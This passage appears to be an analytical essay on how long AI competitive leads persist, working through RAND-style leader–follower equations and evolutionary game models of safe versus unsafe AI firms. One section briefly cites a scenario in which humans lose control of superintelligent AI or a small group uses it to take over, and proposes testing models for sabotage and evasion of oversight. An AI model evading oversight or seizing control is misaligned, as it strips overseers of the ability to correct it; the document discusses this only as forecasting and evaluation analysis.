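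The expected share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If AI doubles the speed of research everywhere, the milestone comes sooner but rivals also copy one another sooner, so the share doesn't change. Building factories and power stations probably won't speed up as much. If the median wait falls from two years to one and the half-life stays at five years, the share rises from 0.71 to 0.83. Faster AI progress therefore makes hardware leads matter more at the milestone, even if software leads matter no more than before.

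The formula also shows that if a lead grows at rate $g$, its expected size at the milestone is $m/(m-g)$ times its starting size, which is finite only if $g$ is smaller than $m$. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario, a lead grows at 0.7 a year, while a two-year median wait means that $m is only 0.35$. The average is then infinite, and so not useful, because a few very late arrivals dominate it. The lead at the median arrival date is a better measure, and in logarithms it is four times as large as it was at the start.

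### If there is no finish line

Arbel and Tokson would object to this exercise because they argue that AI competition has no finish line. They expect countries to go on accumulating military AI capabilities indefinitely, and think the only way to win for good would be to conquer or permanently disable the rival. In their view, leads also erode because companies publish their methods, hire one another's researchers and train models on one another's outputs. They think AI that improves itself would give a lasting lead only if its growth were exponential, which they doubt because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity are likely to be bottlenecks. Without exponential growth, rivals would catch up once their own systems started to improve themselves.

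In the formula, $m$ is zero if there is no finish line, and $k$ is large if knowledge leaks easily. Either condition would make the displacement small or zero, so a reader could consider only the equilibrium.

It's hard to dispute that published capabilities leak, and the measured lags support this. The argument about bottlenecks is weaker. If chips and electricity become the limit, the competition will depend on what takes longest to build, and a follower short of either may need years to catch up. China may be better placed than the United States to expand its power supply, as Arbel and Tokson suggest, but that would change who leads rather than how fast the lead disappears.

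The claim that there is no finish line can be true even if $m$ is not zero. A milestone can matter without ending the competition if it changes what the competitors can do or what can go wrong. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, is built on this kind of threshold. The group doesn't expect whoever "wins the race" to have much of a lead, but it expects humans to lose effective control as AI becomes superintelligent if the race continues. Even if the AI stays under control, a tiny group of people might command the world's only superintelligent systems for some months, and could use that time to take over. A lead that would have disappeared within a year can therefore still matter if whoever holds it does something irreversible first.

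Arbel and Tokson come close to accepting this. They describe building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe as "a race toward a brick wall." If there is a wall, it matters when developers reach it, and leaks mean more of them will reach it soon after the first.

Sytsma gives a different reason to be wary of milestones, arguing that feedback between deployment, learning and investment can produce lasting economic dominance without any dramatic jump in capability. It therefore seems right to watch for a change of regime, from leads that shrink to leads that grow, as well as for capability milestones, although such a change is even harder to date than AC.

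To help settle the disagreement about leaks, researchers could check whether the gap in capability, and not just the lag in days, stays constant as the leader accelerates. If the leader progresses twice as fast as before, a steady three-month lag represents the same gap in capability that a six-month lag used to. It would also help to know how far the leaders' private models are ahead of their public ones. The best test would come after one developer reaches AC. If a rival reaches AC within the usual few months and then speeds up by the same amount, leads leak even when AI does the research. If the rival takes longer than the usual lag, or the leader's advantage keeps growing after the rival reaches AC, self-improvement is producing the kind of lead that Arbel and Tokson consider unlikely.

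Lags between developers can't show whether there is a threshold in risk or control. To find out, evaluators could run the same tests for sabotage and evasion of oversight on each new generation of models. A sharp jump in the results at some capability level would support using that level as the milestone. If the risk rose smoothly, any single date would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would be better to calculate the displacement that remains at several dates.

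## Computing settling time in leader and follower models

An analyst needs a lead's half-life to calculate how much of the lead will remain at the milestone. Half-lives are rarely given for models with several interacting gaps, but they can be calculated from the models' parameters. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* is a good example because it includes its equations and parameter values and measures time in years. Unless credited to Sytsma or another source, the eigenvalues, half-lives, paths and shares below are new calculations from those equations, not RAND's results.

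### RAND's equations

Let $x$, $z$ and $h$ be the leader's lead over the follower in technology quality, deployment and hardware, and let $y$ be the income gap. All are in logarithms, so 0 is parity and 1 means that the leader has about 2.7 times as much. Sytsma models them as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z,h)$$

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau \max(z-h,\,0)$$

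$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h$$

The three $\lambda$s are self-feedbacks, and when one is negative, the gap closes by itself. Learning, $\beta$, is how fast wider deployment improves technology, and deployment feedback, $\rho$, is how fast better technology widens deployment. Reinvestment, $\mu$, turns income into hardware. The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ give the leader a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades.

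Hardware binds when the leader's deployment lead is larger than its hardware lead, and is slack otherwise. When hardware binds, the term with $\tau$ limits deployment, and the leader learns only from the systems it has the hardware to run.

Sytsma also distinguishes fast capital, where investment responds to productivity immediately, from slow capital, where the response takes years. With fast capital and equal borrowing costs, the income gap is $x+z$ if the hardware constraint is slack and $x+h$ if it binds.

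### The stability test

Once the head start has faded, parity is a rest point. With slack hardware, technology and deployment form a system of their own, with the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_x & \beta \\ \rho & \lambda_z \end{pmatrix}$$

Parity is stable if the trace $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ is negative and the determinant $\lambda_x\lambda_z - \beta\rho$ is positive. The first condition means that the gaps tend to close on average. The second means that this tendency is stronger than the loop in which technology and deployment feed each other. If hardware binds and capital is fast, the matrix that matters links technology and hardware:

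$$\begin{pmatrix} \lambda_x & \beta \\ \mu & \lambda_h + \mu \end{pmatrix}$$

Sytsma identifies three loops that can make parity unstable:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up the leader's AI research, so $\lambda_x > 0$.
- **Development flywheel:** deployment improves technology, which widens deployment. With slack hardware, this loop wins if $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$.
- **Hardware moat:** income pays for hardware, which allows more deployment and learning, which raises income. With binding hardware and fast capital, this loop wins if $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$.

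Sytsma links the intelligence explosion to a failure of the trace condition, but the determinant condition fails first. Since $\lambda_z$ is always negative in the simulations, any positive $\lambda_x$ makes $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ negative and therefore less than $\beta\rho$, which is never below zero.

### Results by year 20

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters and marked those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

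| Head start | Capital | Converges | Diverges but stays below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A longer head start barely changes the share of runs that converge, because the head start isn't part of the matrix and so can't change its eigenvalues. But with a longer head start, the gap is already larger when the feedbacks take over, so more of the diverging runs reach a 100-fold gap in time.

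About 28 percent of all runs diverged without reaching 100-fold. Sytsma reports that the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's at year 20. A run can therefore count as divergent even if the gap is still modest after two decades.

In the accompanying essay, Sytsma reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs take only three, and about 14.5 years when the gap comes from accumulation alone. These medians cover only runs that reached the gap within 20 years, so a longer simulation would raise them. The times are measured from the point when AI can replace human labour.

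An intelligence explosion was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached 100-fold, partly because Sytsma's range for $\lambda_x$ contains more positive than negative values. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the other 82 runs and the flywheel for two. The sign of $\lambda_x$ therefore matters more than anything else in the model.

Current evidence on the sign of $\lambda_x$ is mixed. Using data from LM Arena, a leaderboard where people compare models head to head, Raman and colleagues found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag, which suggests a negative $\lambda_x$ for released models. The speedup that Lifland and colleagues inferred at Anthropic could suggest a positive $\lambda_x$, but only if rivals aren't getting a similar boost.

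Hardware also has a large effect on the stability test. With fast capital, only about 5 percent of Sytsma's parameter range passes if hardware is slack, compared with about 20 percent if it binds. The 20 percent figure is close to the share of simulations that converged, which suggests that most of the convergence depends on hardware limiting deployment.

### Stable models that hardly move

The stability test uses only the signs of the trace and determinant. Their sizes give the speed. For a two-by-two matrix the eigenvalues are

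$$\frac{\text{trace} \pm \sqrt{\text{trace}^2 - 4 \times \text{determinant}}}{2}$$

In a stable model with a small determinant, the eigenvalue nearest zero is roughly the determinant divided by the trace. This eigenvalue sets the settling time, so a model that only just passes the stability test takes a very long time to settle.

Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario is one of these. All three self-feedbacks are −0.15, learning is 0.2 and reinvestment is 0.05. With binding hardware and fast capital, the matrix is

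$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.15 & 0.2 \\ 0.05 & -0.10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian at parity has a trace of −0.25 and a determinant of 0.005, so parity is stable. Its eigenvalues are about −0.228 and −0.022 per year. The slower mode has a half-life of about 32 years, and closing 90 percent of the gap takes about 105 years.

The table applies the same calculation to four of Sytsma's scenarios, all with fast capital.

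| Scenario | Leading eigenvalue, slack hardware | Leading eigenvalue, binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.18 (halves in 3.9 years) | −0.22 (halves in 3.1 years) |
| Stable gap | +0.13 (doubles in 5.2 years) | −0.022 (halves in 32 years) |
| Development flywheel | +0.70 (doubles in 1.0 year) | +0.15 (doubles in 4.5 years) |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.14 (doubles in 4.9 years) | +0.20 (doubles in 3.5 years) |

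The stable gap holds only because hardware is the binding constraint. In the flywheel scenario, the gap doubles every year until deployment outruns hardware, then takes more than four years to double. In the intelligence explosion, the hardware constraint makes the gap grow faster, because Sytsma gives this scenario strong reinvestment.

The scaling wall case converges fastest, but even there a gap takes three to four years to halve. If the median wait for the milestone is two years, at least 61 percent of a displacement along the slowest direction will remain, on average, when the milestone arrives. In the stable gap case with binding hardware, the average is 94 percent.

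Slow capital adds another delay. Sytsma shows that with slack hardware, it adds an eigenvalue of $-\delta_K(1-\alpha)$, where $\delta_K$ is the depreciation rate of capital and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. This eigenvalue is always negative, so it can't make a stable model unstable. But with $\alpha = 0.3$ and depreciation of 7 to 12 percent a year, the corresponding half-life is 8 to 14 years. An analyst who used the scaling wall's half-life for income would expect the gap to close much too soon.

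Two models with opposite long-run outcomes can also differ so little at first that the choice between them hardly matters for a milestone 18 months away. Suppose the leader in the stable-gap scenario starts with equal leads in technology, deployment and hardware, which together give it 2.7 times the follower's income. The ratio is still 2.7 after 18 months and falls to 2.0 after 20 years. Raising reinvestment from 0.05 to 0.08 makes parity unstable, and the ratio is then 2.8 after 18 months and 5.0 after 20 years.

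An eigenvalue's half-life describes a displacement along its eigenvector. From the starting point in this example, the income gap in the stable version takes about 36 years to halve, not 32. Calculating the whole path is safer when the starting gaps are known.

### Leads that grow before they shrink

The stable examples so far have moved slowly towards parity, but a stable model can also move away from it first. Ecologists measure this with reactivity, a quantity Michael Neubert and Hal Caswell introduced in 1997. Reactivity is the greatest initial growth rate of a small displacement. Verdy and Caswell (2008) explain in *Sensitivity analysis of reactive ecological dynamics* that it is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the matrix, $(M + M^{\mathsf T})/2$. If it is positive, some displacements grow before they vanish.

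The formula comes from looking at the length of a displacement $v$. At the start, its length grows at the relative rate

$$\frac{v^{\mathsf T} M v}{v^{\mathsf T} v}$$

This expression depends only on the symmetric part of $M$, which replaces the two cross-feedbacks with their average. The expression's largest value over all directions is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part.

Suppose hardware is slack, both self-feedbacks are −0.3, learning is 0.05 and deployment feedback is 1.0. Better technology then widens deployment quickly, but deployment teaches the leader little. The matrix and its symmetric part are

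$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & 0.05 \\ 1.0 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{M+M^{\mathsf T}}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & 0.525 \\ 0.525 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The trace of $M$ is −0.6 and its determinant is 0.04, so parity is stable. The eigenvalues of $M$ are about −0.52 and −0.08. But the symmetric part of $M$ has eigenvalues of −0.825 and +0.225, so if a leader had equal leads in technology and deployment, its combined lead would at first grow at 22.5 percent a year.

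The next table tracks the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's, with fast capital. In the first row, the leader starts one log unit ahead in technology and level with the follower in deployment. In the second, the leader starts level in technology and one log unit ahead in deployment.

| Initial lead | Start | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2.7 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
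| Deployment | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Both leaders begin with the same income advantage and end up at parity. But the technology leader's advantage peaks at about 6.2 after 3.3 years and takes about 13 years to return to its starting level. At an 18-month milestone, the income ratio would have almost doubled, although someone who knew only that parity was stable would expect the gap to have narrowed.

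This depends on the leader having plenty of hardware. Its deployment lead reaches almost fourfold after about 4.3 years, so its hardware lead must be at least that large by then to avoid limiting deployment. If the leader starts with no hardware lead, hardware limits it from the start and the income gap begins to fall immediately. A fourfold hardware lead is plausible. MeriTalk reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though a count of buildings only roughly indicates computing capacity.

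The parameters are also at the edge of Sytsma's ranges, but stable models with some reactivity are common inside them. When both self-feedbacks are negative, the conditions are

$$\text{stable: } \beta\rho < \lambda_x\lambda_z \qquad\qquad \text{reactive: } \left(\frac{\beta+\rho}{2}\right)^2 > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

If learning and deployment feedback are equal, the two left-hand sides are the same, and no model can be both stable and reactive. The more unequal they are, the more easily a model can be both. With slack hardware and fast capital, about 52 percent of the stable part of Sytsma's range is reactive, though often only mildly.

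Yang, Coyte and colleagues (2023) found in *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability* that when species help one another, as technology and deployment do here, ecological communities that become reactive tend to become unstable too. They also found that reactivity can predict extinctions better than stability does when disturbances are frequent. That may be relevant to AI, where a new release can disturb the gap before the effects of the last one have faded.

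Reactivity depends on how the analyst measures distance from parity. Lutscher (2019), in *Reactivity*, notes that stability doesn't depend on this choice, and that a system with only one variable can't be reactive. In the example, a lead in technology alone at first shrinks at 0.3 a year by the usual straight-line distance, while the income gap grows at 0.7. Verdy and Caswell show how to give some variables more weight than others. For income, it is simpler to add the first two equations:

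$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (\lambda_x+\rho)\,x + (\beta+\lambda_z)\,z$$

So with slack hardware and fast capital, a lead in technology alone widens the income gap at first whenever $\rho$ exceeds the rate at which the technology gap closes by itself.

Verdy and Caswell measure how large the growth can get with the amplification envelope, which gives the greatest possible size of an initially small displacement at each later date, relative to its starting size. Here it peaks at 1.5 after 3.7 years. The income ratio grows much more than that because income adds the two gaps together and a ratio grows faster than its logarithm.

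*Functional motifs in food webs and networks* explains that a system is at least as reactive as any of its parts. So if technology and deployment are reactive as a pair, the model is still reactive with slow capital added. A binding hardware constraint is different because it changes how technology and deployment affect each other.

### What linear models with constant parameters cannot show

In RAND's model, whether a lead lasts doesn't depend on its size. Once the head start has faded, doubling every gap doubles all later gaps, even if hardware becomes or stops being a constraint along the way. The model therefore has no threshold above which a lead becomes permanent and below which it erodes, and it can't have separate stable equilibria at parity and at dominance. If real competition has such thresholds, no choice of parameters will reproduce them.

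Unstable paths eventually become implausible because the logarithm of the income ratio grows exponentially, which makes the ratio itself grow much faster. With an eigenvalue of 0.3 per year, a 100-fold income gap becomes a 500-fold gap after one year and a 4,400-fold gap after two. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The model's estimate of how long a small lead takes to double is therefore more believable than its estimate of the gap after two decades.

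The model also cannot explain why the lead switches between blocs. Every cross-feedback is zero or positive, so once all the gaps favour one bloc, they always will. Yet the United States and China have repeatedly traded the lead in AI model performance. To reproduce these switches, an analyst would have to add random breakthroughs, which Sytsma leaves out, or start with each bloc ahead in something different.

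The models also assume constant parameters, but Sytsma acknowledges that learning might strengthen as AI systems generate more valuable data, and that new hardware bottlenecks might appear as old ones ease. Either change could make a stable model unstable partway along its path, and an eigenvalue calculated at the start would not predict this.

In Gan's model, a changing parameter can greatly affect how long the follower takes to catch up, even when the capability gap stays the same. Suppose the leader and the follower both pause, with the follower six months behind, and the follower then secretly resumes. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, only 5.7, because its computing power keeps growing during the pause. An analyst who tracked only the capability gap would miss this change.

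## Computing settling time in evolutionary models

In the leader and follower models, the equations give how fast a lead grows or shrinks. In an evolutionary model, the settling time depends on how often firms revise their strategies, whom they copy and how often they try something new.

### Safe and unsafe firms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two firms for supremacy in some area of AI. A safe firm needs $W$ rounds of development to finish and pays a safety cost $c$ in each. An unsafe firm avoids this cost and works $s$ times as fast, so it finishes in $W/s$ rounds. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, which the firms split if they tie. Each round also brings a smaller market benefit $b$, which the firms divide in proportion to their speeds. In each round, an unsafe firm has probability $p_{fo}$ of being found out and earning nothing for that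 round. With probability $p_r$, it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

A firm's strategy can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe firm starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

Firms change strategy by imitation. A firm with payoff $f_A$ looks at another firm with payoff $f_B$ and copies its strategy with probability

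$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the intensity of selection. If $\beta=0$, firms copy at random, and if $\beta$ is large, they almost always copy the more successful firm. Occasionally a firm also switches strategy at random, which Han and colleagues call a mutation, as biologists do. They assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. All the firms therefore follow the same strategy nearly all the time, and the stationary distribution gives the share of time they spend on each.

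When the prize is much larger than the market benefits, two thresholds summarise the results. Two safe firms each earn $B/2W$ per round from the prize, and two unsafe firms each earn $(1-p_r)sB/2W$. Firms are therefore better off if everyone is safe when

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

Whether imitation favours safety depends on how each strategy does against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe firm gets half the prize against a safe rival and none against an unsafe one. An unsafe firm gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it gets there faster. Safety comes out ahead only if

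$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

The strategy that does better against an even mix is called risk-dominant. In a large population, a single firm using it is more likely to convert everyone else than a single firm using the other strategy would be. The two thresholds give three zones, shown here for unsafe firms that work 1.5 times as fast:

| Zone | Disaster probability | Better for the firms | Favoured by imitation |
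|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe behaviour only in the dilemma zone. But they measure welfare by the firms' own payoffs, so a regulator who also counted harm to the public would want to intervene at lower disaster probabilities.

Recent models of AI governance add more kinds of players but keep the evolutionary approach. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models developers, users, regulators and media commentators as separate populations. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies users who decide how closely to monitor developers, and uses the same imitation rule, rare mutations and stationary distribution.

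Bashir and colleagues also plot paths over time, which show changes that a long-run average would hide. When monitoring is moderately expensive, developers cycle between mostly safe and mostly unsafe behaviour. When it is very expensive, most users at first adopt AI without checking it, developers take advantage by becoming unsafe, and users then stop using AI. The harm to users comes during the transient, because nobody uses the unsafe systems in the settled state.

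### Two clocks

Han and colleagues' model has two time scales. The first is the number of rounds within a race, which is the scale used for $W$. The second is the number of times firms compare payoffs and revise their strategies.

The paper's main conclusion about timing concerns the first clock. If $W$ is small, the prize is worth a lot per round and speed matters most. If $W$ is very large, the market benefits matter more, safe strategies usually prevail, and the firms might even gain from taking more risks. The stationary distribution describes behaviour as the second clock runs without limit. So a result for "early" AI supremacy describes what firms do in a short race after revising their strategies indefinitely.

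The payoffs that firms compare are averages over a whole race, including the prize. This causes a problem if the prize is the milestone, because firms would have to see races finish to learn from these payoffs by imitation, and the first finish would already be the milestone.

The model makes more sense if firms run many smaller races first and carry their habits from one to the next. Han and colleagues define supremacy within a particular domain. They suggest that AGI would require solving several subproblems on different timescales, but leave that case for future work. Firms could also work out the payoffs in advance, but then they wouldn't need an imitation process.

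### A hundred firms that start out safe

The next example uses mostly the paper's values: $s=1.5$, $W=100$, $B=10{,}000$, $b=4$, $c=1$, $p_{fo}=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$. The disaster probability is 0.7, which is in the dilemma zone. The payoffs, probabilities and waiting times are new calculations from the model's formulas.

| Payoff per round | Against a safe firm | Against an unsafe firm |
|---|---|---|
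| Safe firm | 51.0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe firm | 45.4 | 23.0 |

Conditionally safe firms do almost exactly as well as safe ones, so the example leaves them out. They respond to an unsafe rival by dropping their own precautions, but the rival still wins the prize.

Against an even mix of rivals, unsafe firms earn 34 and safe firms 26, so imitation favours unsafe behaviour in the long run. But if all 100 firms start out safe and one defects, the defector earns 45.4 while the others average 50.5, so it will probably switch back. The two strategies earn almost the same when 20 firms are unsafe, and unsafe firms earn more only when there are at least 21 of them.

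Unsafe behaviour can still get past this barrier by luck, because firms sometimes copy a less successful rival. The chance that a single defector eventually converts all $Z$ firms is its fixation probability:

$$\rho = \left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}\prod_{j=1}^{i}e^{-\beta\Delta_j}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is how much more unsafe firms earn than safe ones when $j$ firms are unsafe. With 100 firms, $\rho$ is about 1 in 2,600, while the chance that a single safe firm converts 99 unsafe ones is about 1 in $10^{38}$. In the stationary distribution, firms therefore behave unsafely practically all of the time.

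To turn this into a waiting time, we need to know how often defectors appear. Suppose each firm reconsiders its strategy once a month and switches at random 0.1 percent of the time. A new defector then appears every ten months, and it takes about 2,600 of them to get one success:

$$\frac{1}{Z\mu\rho} = \frac{2{,}620}{100\times 0.001} \approx 26{,}200 \text{ months}$$

where $\mu$ is the share of revisions that are random switches. That is about 2,200 years. A reader who saw only the stationary distribution would expect unsafe behaviour, but for any practical purpose these firms are safe.

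The takeover itself is quick, lasting about 29 months on average according to the formula in Antal and Scheuring's *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*. Most of the 2,200 years is spent waiting for an attempt that succeeds, so the lack of a visible trend towards unsafe behaviour would be weak evidence of how fast the change would be once it began.

The wait is also very sensitive to $\beta$, which nobody has measured for AI developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies the same race with $\beta=1$, where a lone defector's chance of converting 100 firms falls to about 1 in $10^{23}$ because firms hardly ever copy a less successful rival.

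Only part of the dilemma zone has a barrier like this. In a large population, a lone defector earns less than safe firms only if the disaster probability $p_r$ is above roughly $1-1/(2s)$, which is 0.67 here. At $p_r = 0.6$, which Han and colleagues use in several examples, the first defector earns more than everyone else and takes over about 64 percent of the time.

### Six firms

The number of companies building the most capable models is much closer to six than to 100, which is a convenient population size for a simulation. With six firms and the original disaster probability of 0.7, the barrier practically disappears. A lone defector still earns 45.4, but each safe firm now meets it in one of five races instead of one in 99, so the safe firms' average falls to 41.2. The defector takes over about half the time. With these payoffs, a lone defector earns more than its rivals in any population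 of nine firms or fewer.

This result depends on firms comparing themselves with one another. Defecting lowers the defector's payoff from 51 to 45.4, and it looks successful only because it hurts the defector's rivals even more. A firm that cared only about its own payoff would keep choosing safety as long as the others did.

Even without a barrier, one firm has to defect first. If six firms revise their strategies monthly and switch at random in 0.1 percent of revisions, a defector appears only once every 14 years on average. The next table gives the average time until half of the firms are unsafe, starting with all of them safe. These times are calculated without the earlier assumption that defectors appear one at a time.

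| Share of revisions that are random switches | 100 firms | 6 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,300 years | 27 years |
| 1% | 12 years | 34 months |
| 5% | 12 months | 8.5 months |

With 100 firms, a tenfold increase in random switching cuts the waiting time by a factor of about 100, because several defectors can be present at once and together push the population towards the barrier. Han and colleagues' method takes the mutation rate towards zero, which makes the stationary distribution easy to calculate but the waiting time infinite.

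If the median wait for the milestone is two years, six firms that switch at random 1 percent of the time have roughly even odds of becoming mostly unsafe before it arrives. At 0.1 percent, they would probably still be safe. To apply the model to the next few years, an analyst therefore needs to estimate how often labs try a different approach to safety, which matters more here than estimating the prize more precisely.

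Firms may also reconsider their safety strategy more or less often than once a month. If they do so only once a quarter, every number in the table triples.

### Mixing times and fixation times

Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, give a general way to measure how long a random process takes to settle. Let $P_t(n)$ be the probability that $n$ individuals use a given strategy at time $t$, and $\psi^*(n)$ its long-run value. The distance between the two distributions is

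$$d(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_n \left|P_t(n)-\psi^*(n)\right|$$

and the mixing time is the first time at which this distance falls to some chosen level, such as a quarter. It is the settling time of a stationary distribution. The fixation time, by contrast, measures how long a population without mutation takes to become uniform, whichever strategy wins.

Fixation time and mixing time can move in opposite directions. Black and colleagues study coordination games, in which each strategy does best when most others use it too, as in the race with a disaster probability of 0.7. Under stronger selection, such a population becomes uniform sooner but has more difficulty leaving the wrong uniform state, so the fixation time falls and the mixing time rises. The mixing time also grows exponentially with population size. An analyst who finds a short fixation time might conclude that the stationary distribution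 is a good guide to the near future when it is a very poor one.

By contrast, when rare strategies always do better than common ones, the strategies coexist, and stronger selection shortens the mixing time by pulling the population towards a stable mix. So the first thing to check is whether a lone defector gains or loses.

Settling time also depends on the starting state. Suppose the 100 firms switch at random 0.1 percent of the time. If all of them start safe, the distance to the long-run distribution takes about 1,800 years to fall to a quarter, whereas if all of them start unsafe, the population is already close to that distribution.

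Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, explain that when mutations are rare, models often settle in two steps. The probabilities first approach an intermediate distribution that depends on the starting state, then move slowly to the stationary one. If the milestone falls between the two steps, the intermediate distribution is the better forecast. They also warn that fixation times can vary so widely that the mean is a poor guide, which applies to the waits above too. For example, a process with a mean wait of 12 years and a constant monthly chance of escape would have about a 15 percent chance of escaping within two years.

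### Noise and neighbours

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that how quickly evolutionary models settle depends on who meets whom. History largely determines what people do in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but if people interact with a small set of neighbours, evolutionary forces can plausibly determine the outcome. Those forces favour the risk-dominant strategy.

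Populations settle faster when interaction is local, because a small group can change by itself. Suppose the firms in the example were arranged in a circle, competed only with their two immediate neighbours, and usually chose their best response instead of imitating. A firm with one safe and one unsafe neighbour would earn 34 by being unsafe and 26 by being safe. Two adjacent unsafe firms would therefore keep each other unsafe and their neighbours would follow, so two adjacent defectors would be enough to shift the population, instead of 21 at once.

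AI firms don't compete in a circle, and the effect of a more realistic network is hard to guess. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated the race with imitation on several kinds of network. On square lattices, where every firm has the same number of neighbours, unsafe behaviour was about as common as in a fully mixed population. On scale-free networks, where a few firms have many more connections than the rest, it was less common in almost all the cases they tried. These results describe where the population ends up. A network that makes unsafe behaviour rarer in the long run could still let it spread faster at first.

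Populations can also settle quickly without local interaction if there is enough noise. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, study a large population in which people usually choose the best response to what everyone else is doing but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. They find that the wait for the risk-dominant strategy to spread grows exponentially with population size if noise is below a critical level, but stays bounded at any population size if noise is above it. With an initial error rate of about 5 percent, the wait is around 20 to 50 periods if each person revises once per period on average.

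The race has a similar threshold. In a very large population, the barrier disappears when random switches exceed about 1.7 percent of revisions, which is why the 100 firms take 12 years at 1 percent and 12 months at 5 percent.

Kreindler and Young point out that a population with fixed differences in taste behaves much like one whose members make mistakes, so noise in these models can represent either. If AI firms differ enough in how much they value safety, some will be unsafe from the start, and their example could lead the others past the barrier.

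Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, give a test that covers both routes. They call convergence fast if the population reaches a set of states within a time that stays bounded as the population grows, and then leaves it only slowly. To prove the first part, it is enough to find a quantity, such as the share of people using the risk-dominant strategy, that is expected to rise by at least a fixed amount per period until the population reaches those states. A quantity can't be used if its expected change is negative anywhere along the way, as it is for the 100 firms when only a few are unsafe.

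In one of their examples, people in a circle respond to two neighbours and two others drawn at random. Convergence is fast if they choose the wrong strategy more than 6.5 percent of the time. At error rates just above that, over 90 percent of them end up using the risk-dominant strategy.

All of these bounds describe how settling time changes as the population grows. With only six firms, settling time can be short even if it grows exponentially with population size. It can also be too long for a milestone two years away, even if it stays bounded as the population grows. An analyst making a particular forecast therefore has to calculate the settling time itself.

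### Predictions for the intermediate term

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, tested how well learning models predict what people do. They used data from three two-stage games in which people played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In all three, the theory of perfect equilibrium predicts that one side will get nearly everything. A perfect equilibrium is a strategic equilibrium that rules out threats a player wouldn't carry out.

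- **Market game.** Several buyers, usually nine, bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each of them, and a single seller accepts or rejects the highest bid. In equilibrium, the price is 995 or 1,000.
- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes how to divide 1,000 tokens, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. In equilibrium, the proposer demands 995 or 1,000.
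- **Best-shot game.** Two players decide in turn how much of a public good to provide, and only the larger contribution counts. In equilibrium, the first provides nothing and earns \$3.70, and the second provides four units and earns \$0.42.

Subjects in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States played the market and ultimatum games. In the market game, bids varied widely at first, but by round ten the price had reached equilibrium in all four countries. In the best-shot game, the equilibrium outcome was the most common one by round ten. In the ultimatum game, behaviour stayed far from equilibrium. The most common demand in round one was 500 in every country. By round ten it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it was 600 in Israel and either 550 or 600 in Japan.

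Roth and Erev then simulated the games with a simple learning rule. Each player has a propensity $q_k$ to use strategy $k$ and chooses it with probability $q_k/\sum_j q_j$. If the strategy earns $x$, its propensity rises by $x$. Payoffs therefore change behaviour a lot at first, then less and less. Roth and Erev compared three versions of this rule. One drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1 percent, another makes players keep experimenting with similar strategies, and the third adds gradual forgetting to the experimentation.

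Over the very long run, the versions give different results. In a simplified ultimatum game with ten units to divide and random starting propensities, the equilibrium demand is nine. After 100,000 rounds, the most common demand was eight or nine in 92 of 100 simulations with forgetting, but in only 22 of 100 with the 1 percent cutoff. In five simulations of a million rounds, the version with forgetting reached nine every time, and the other two versions did not.

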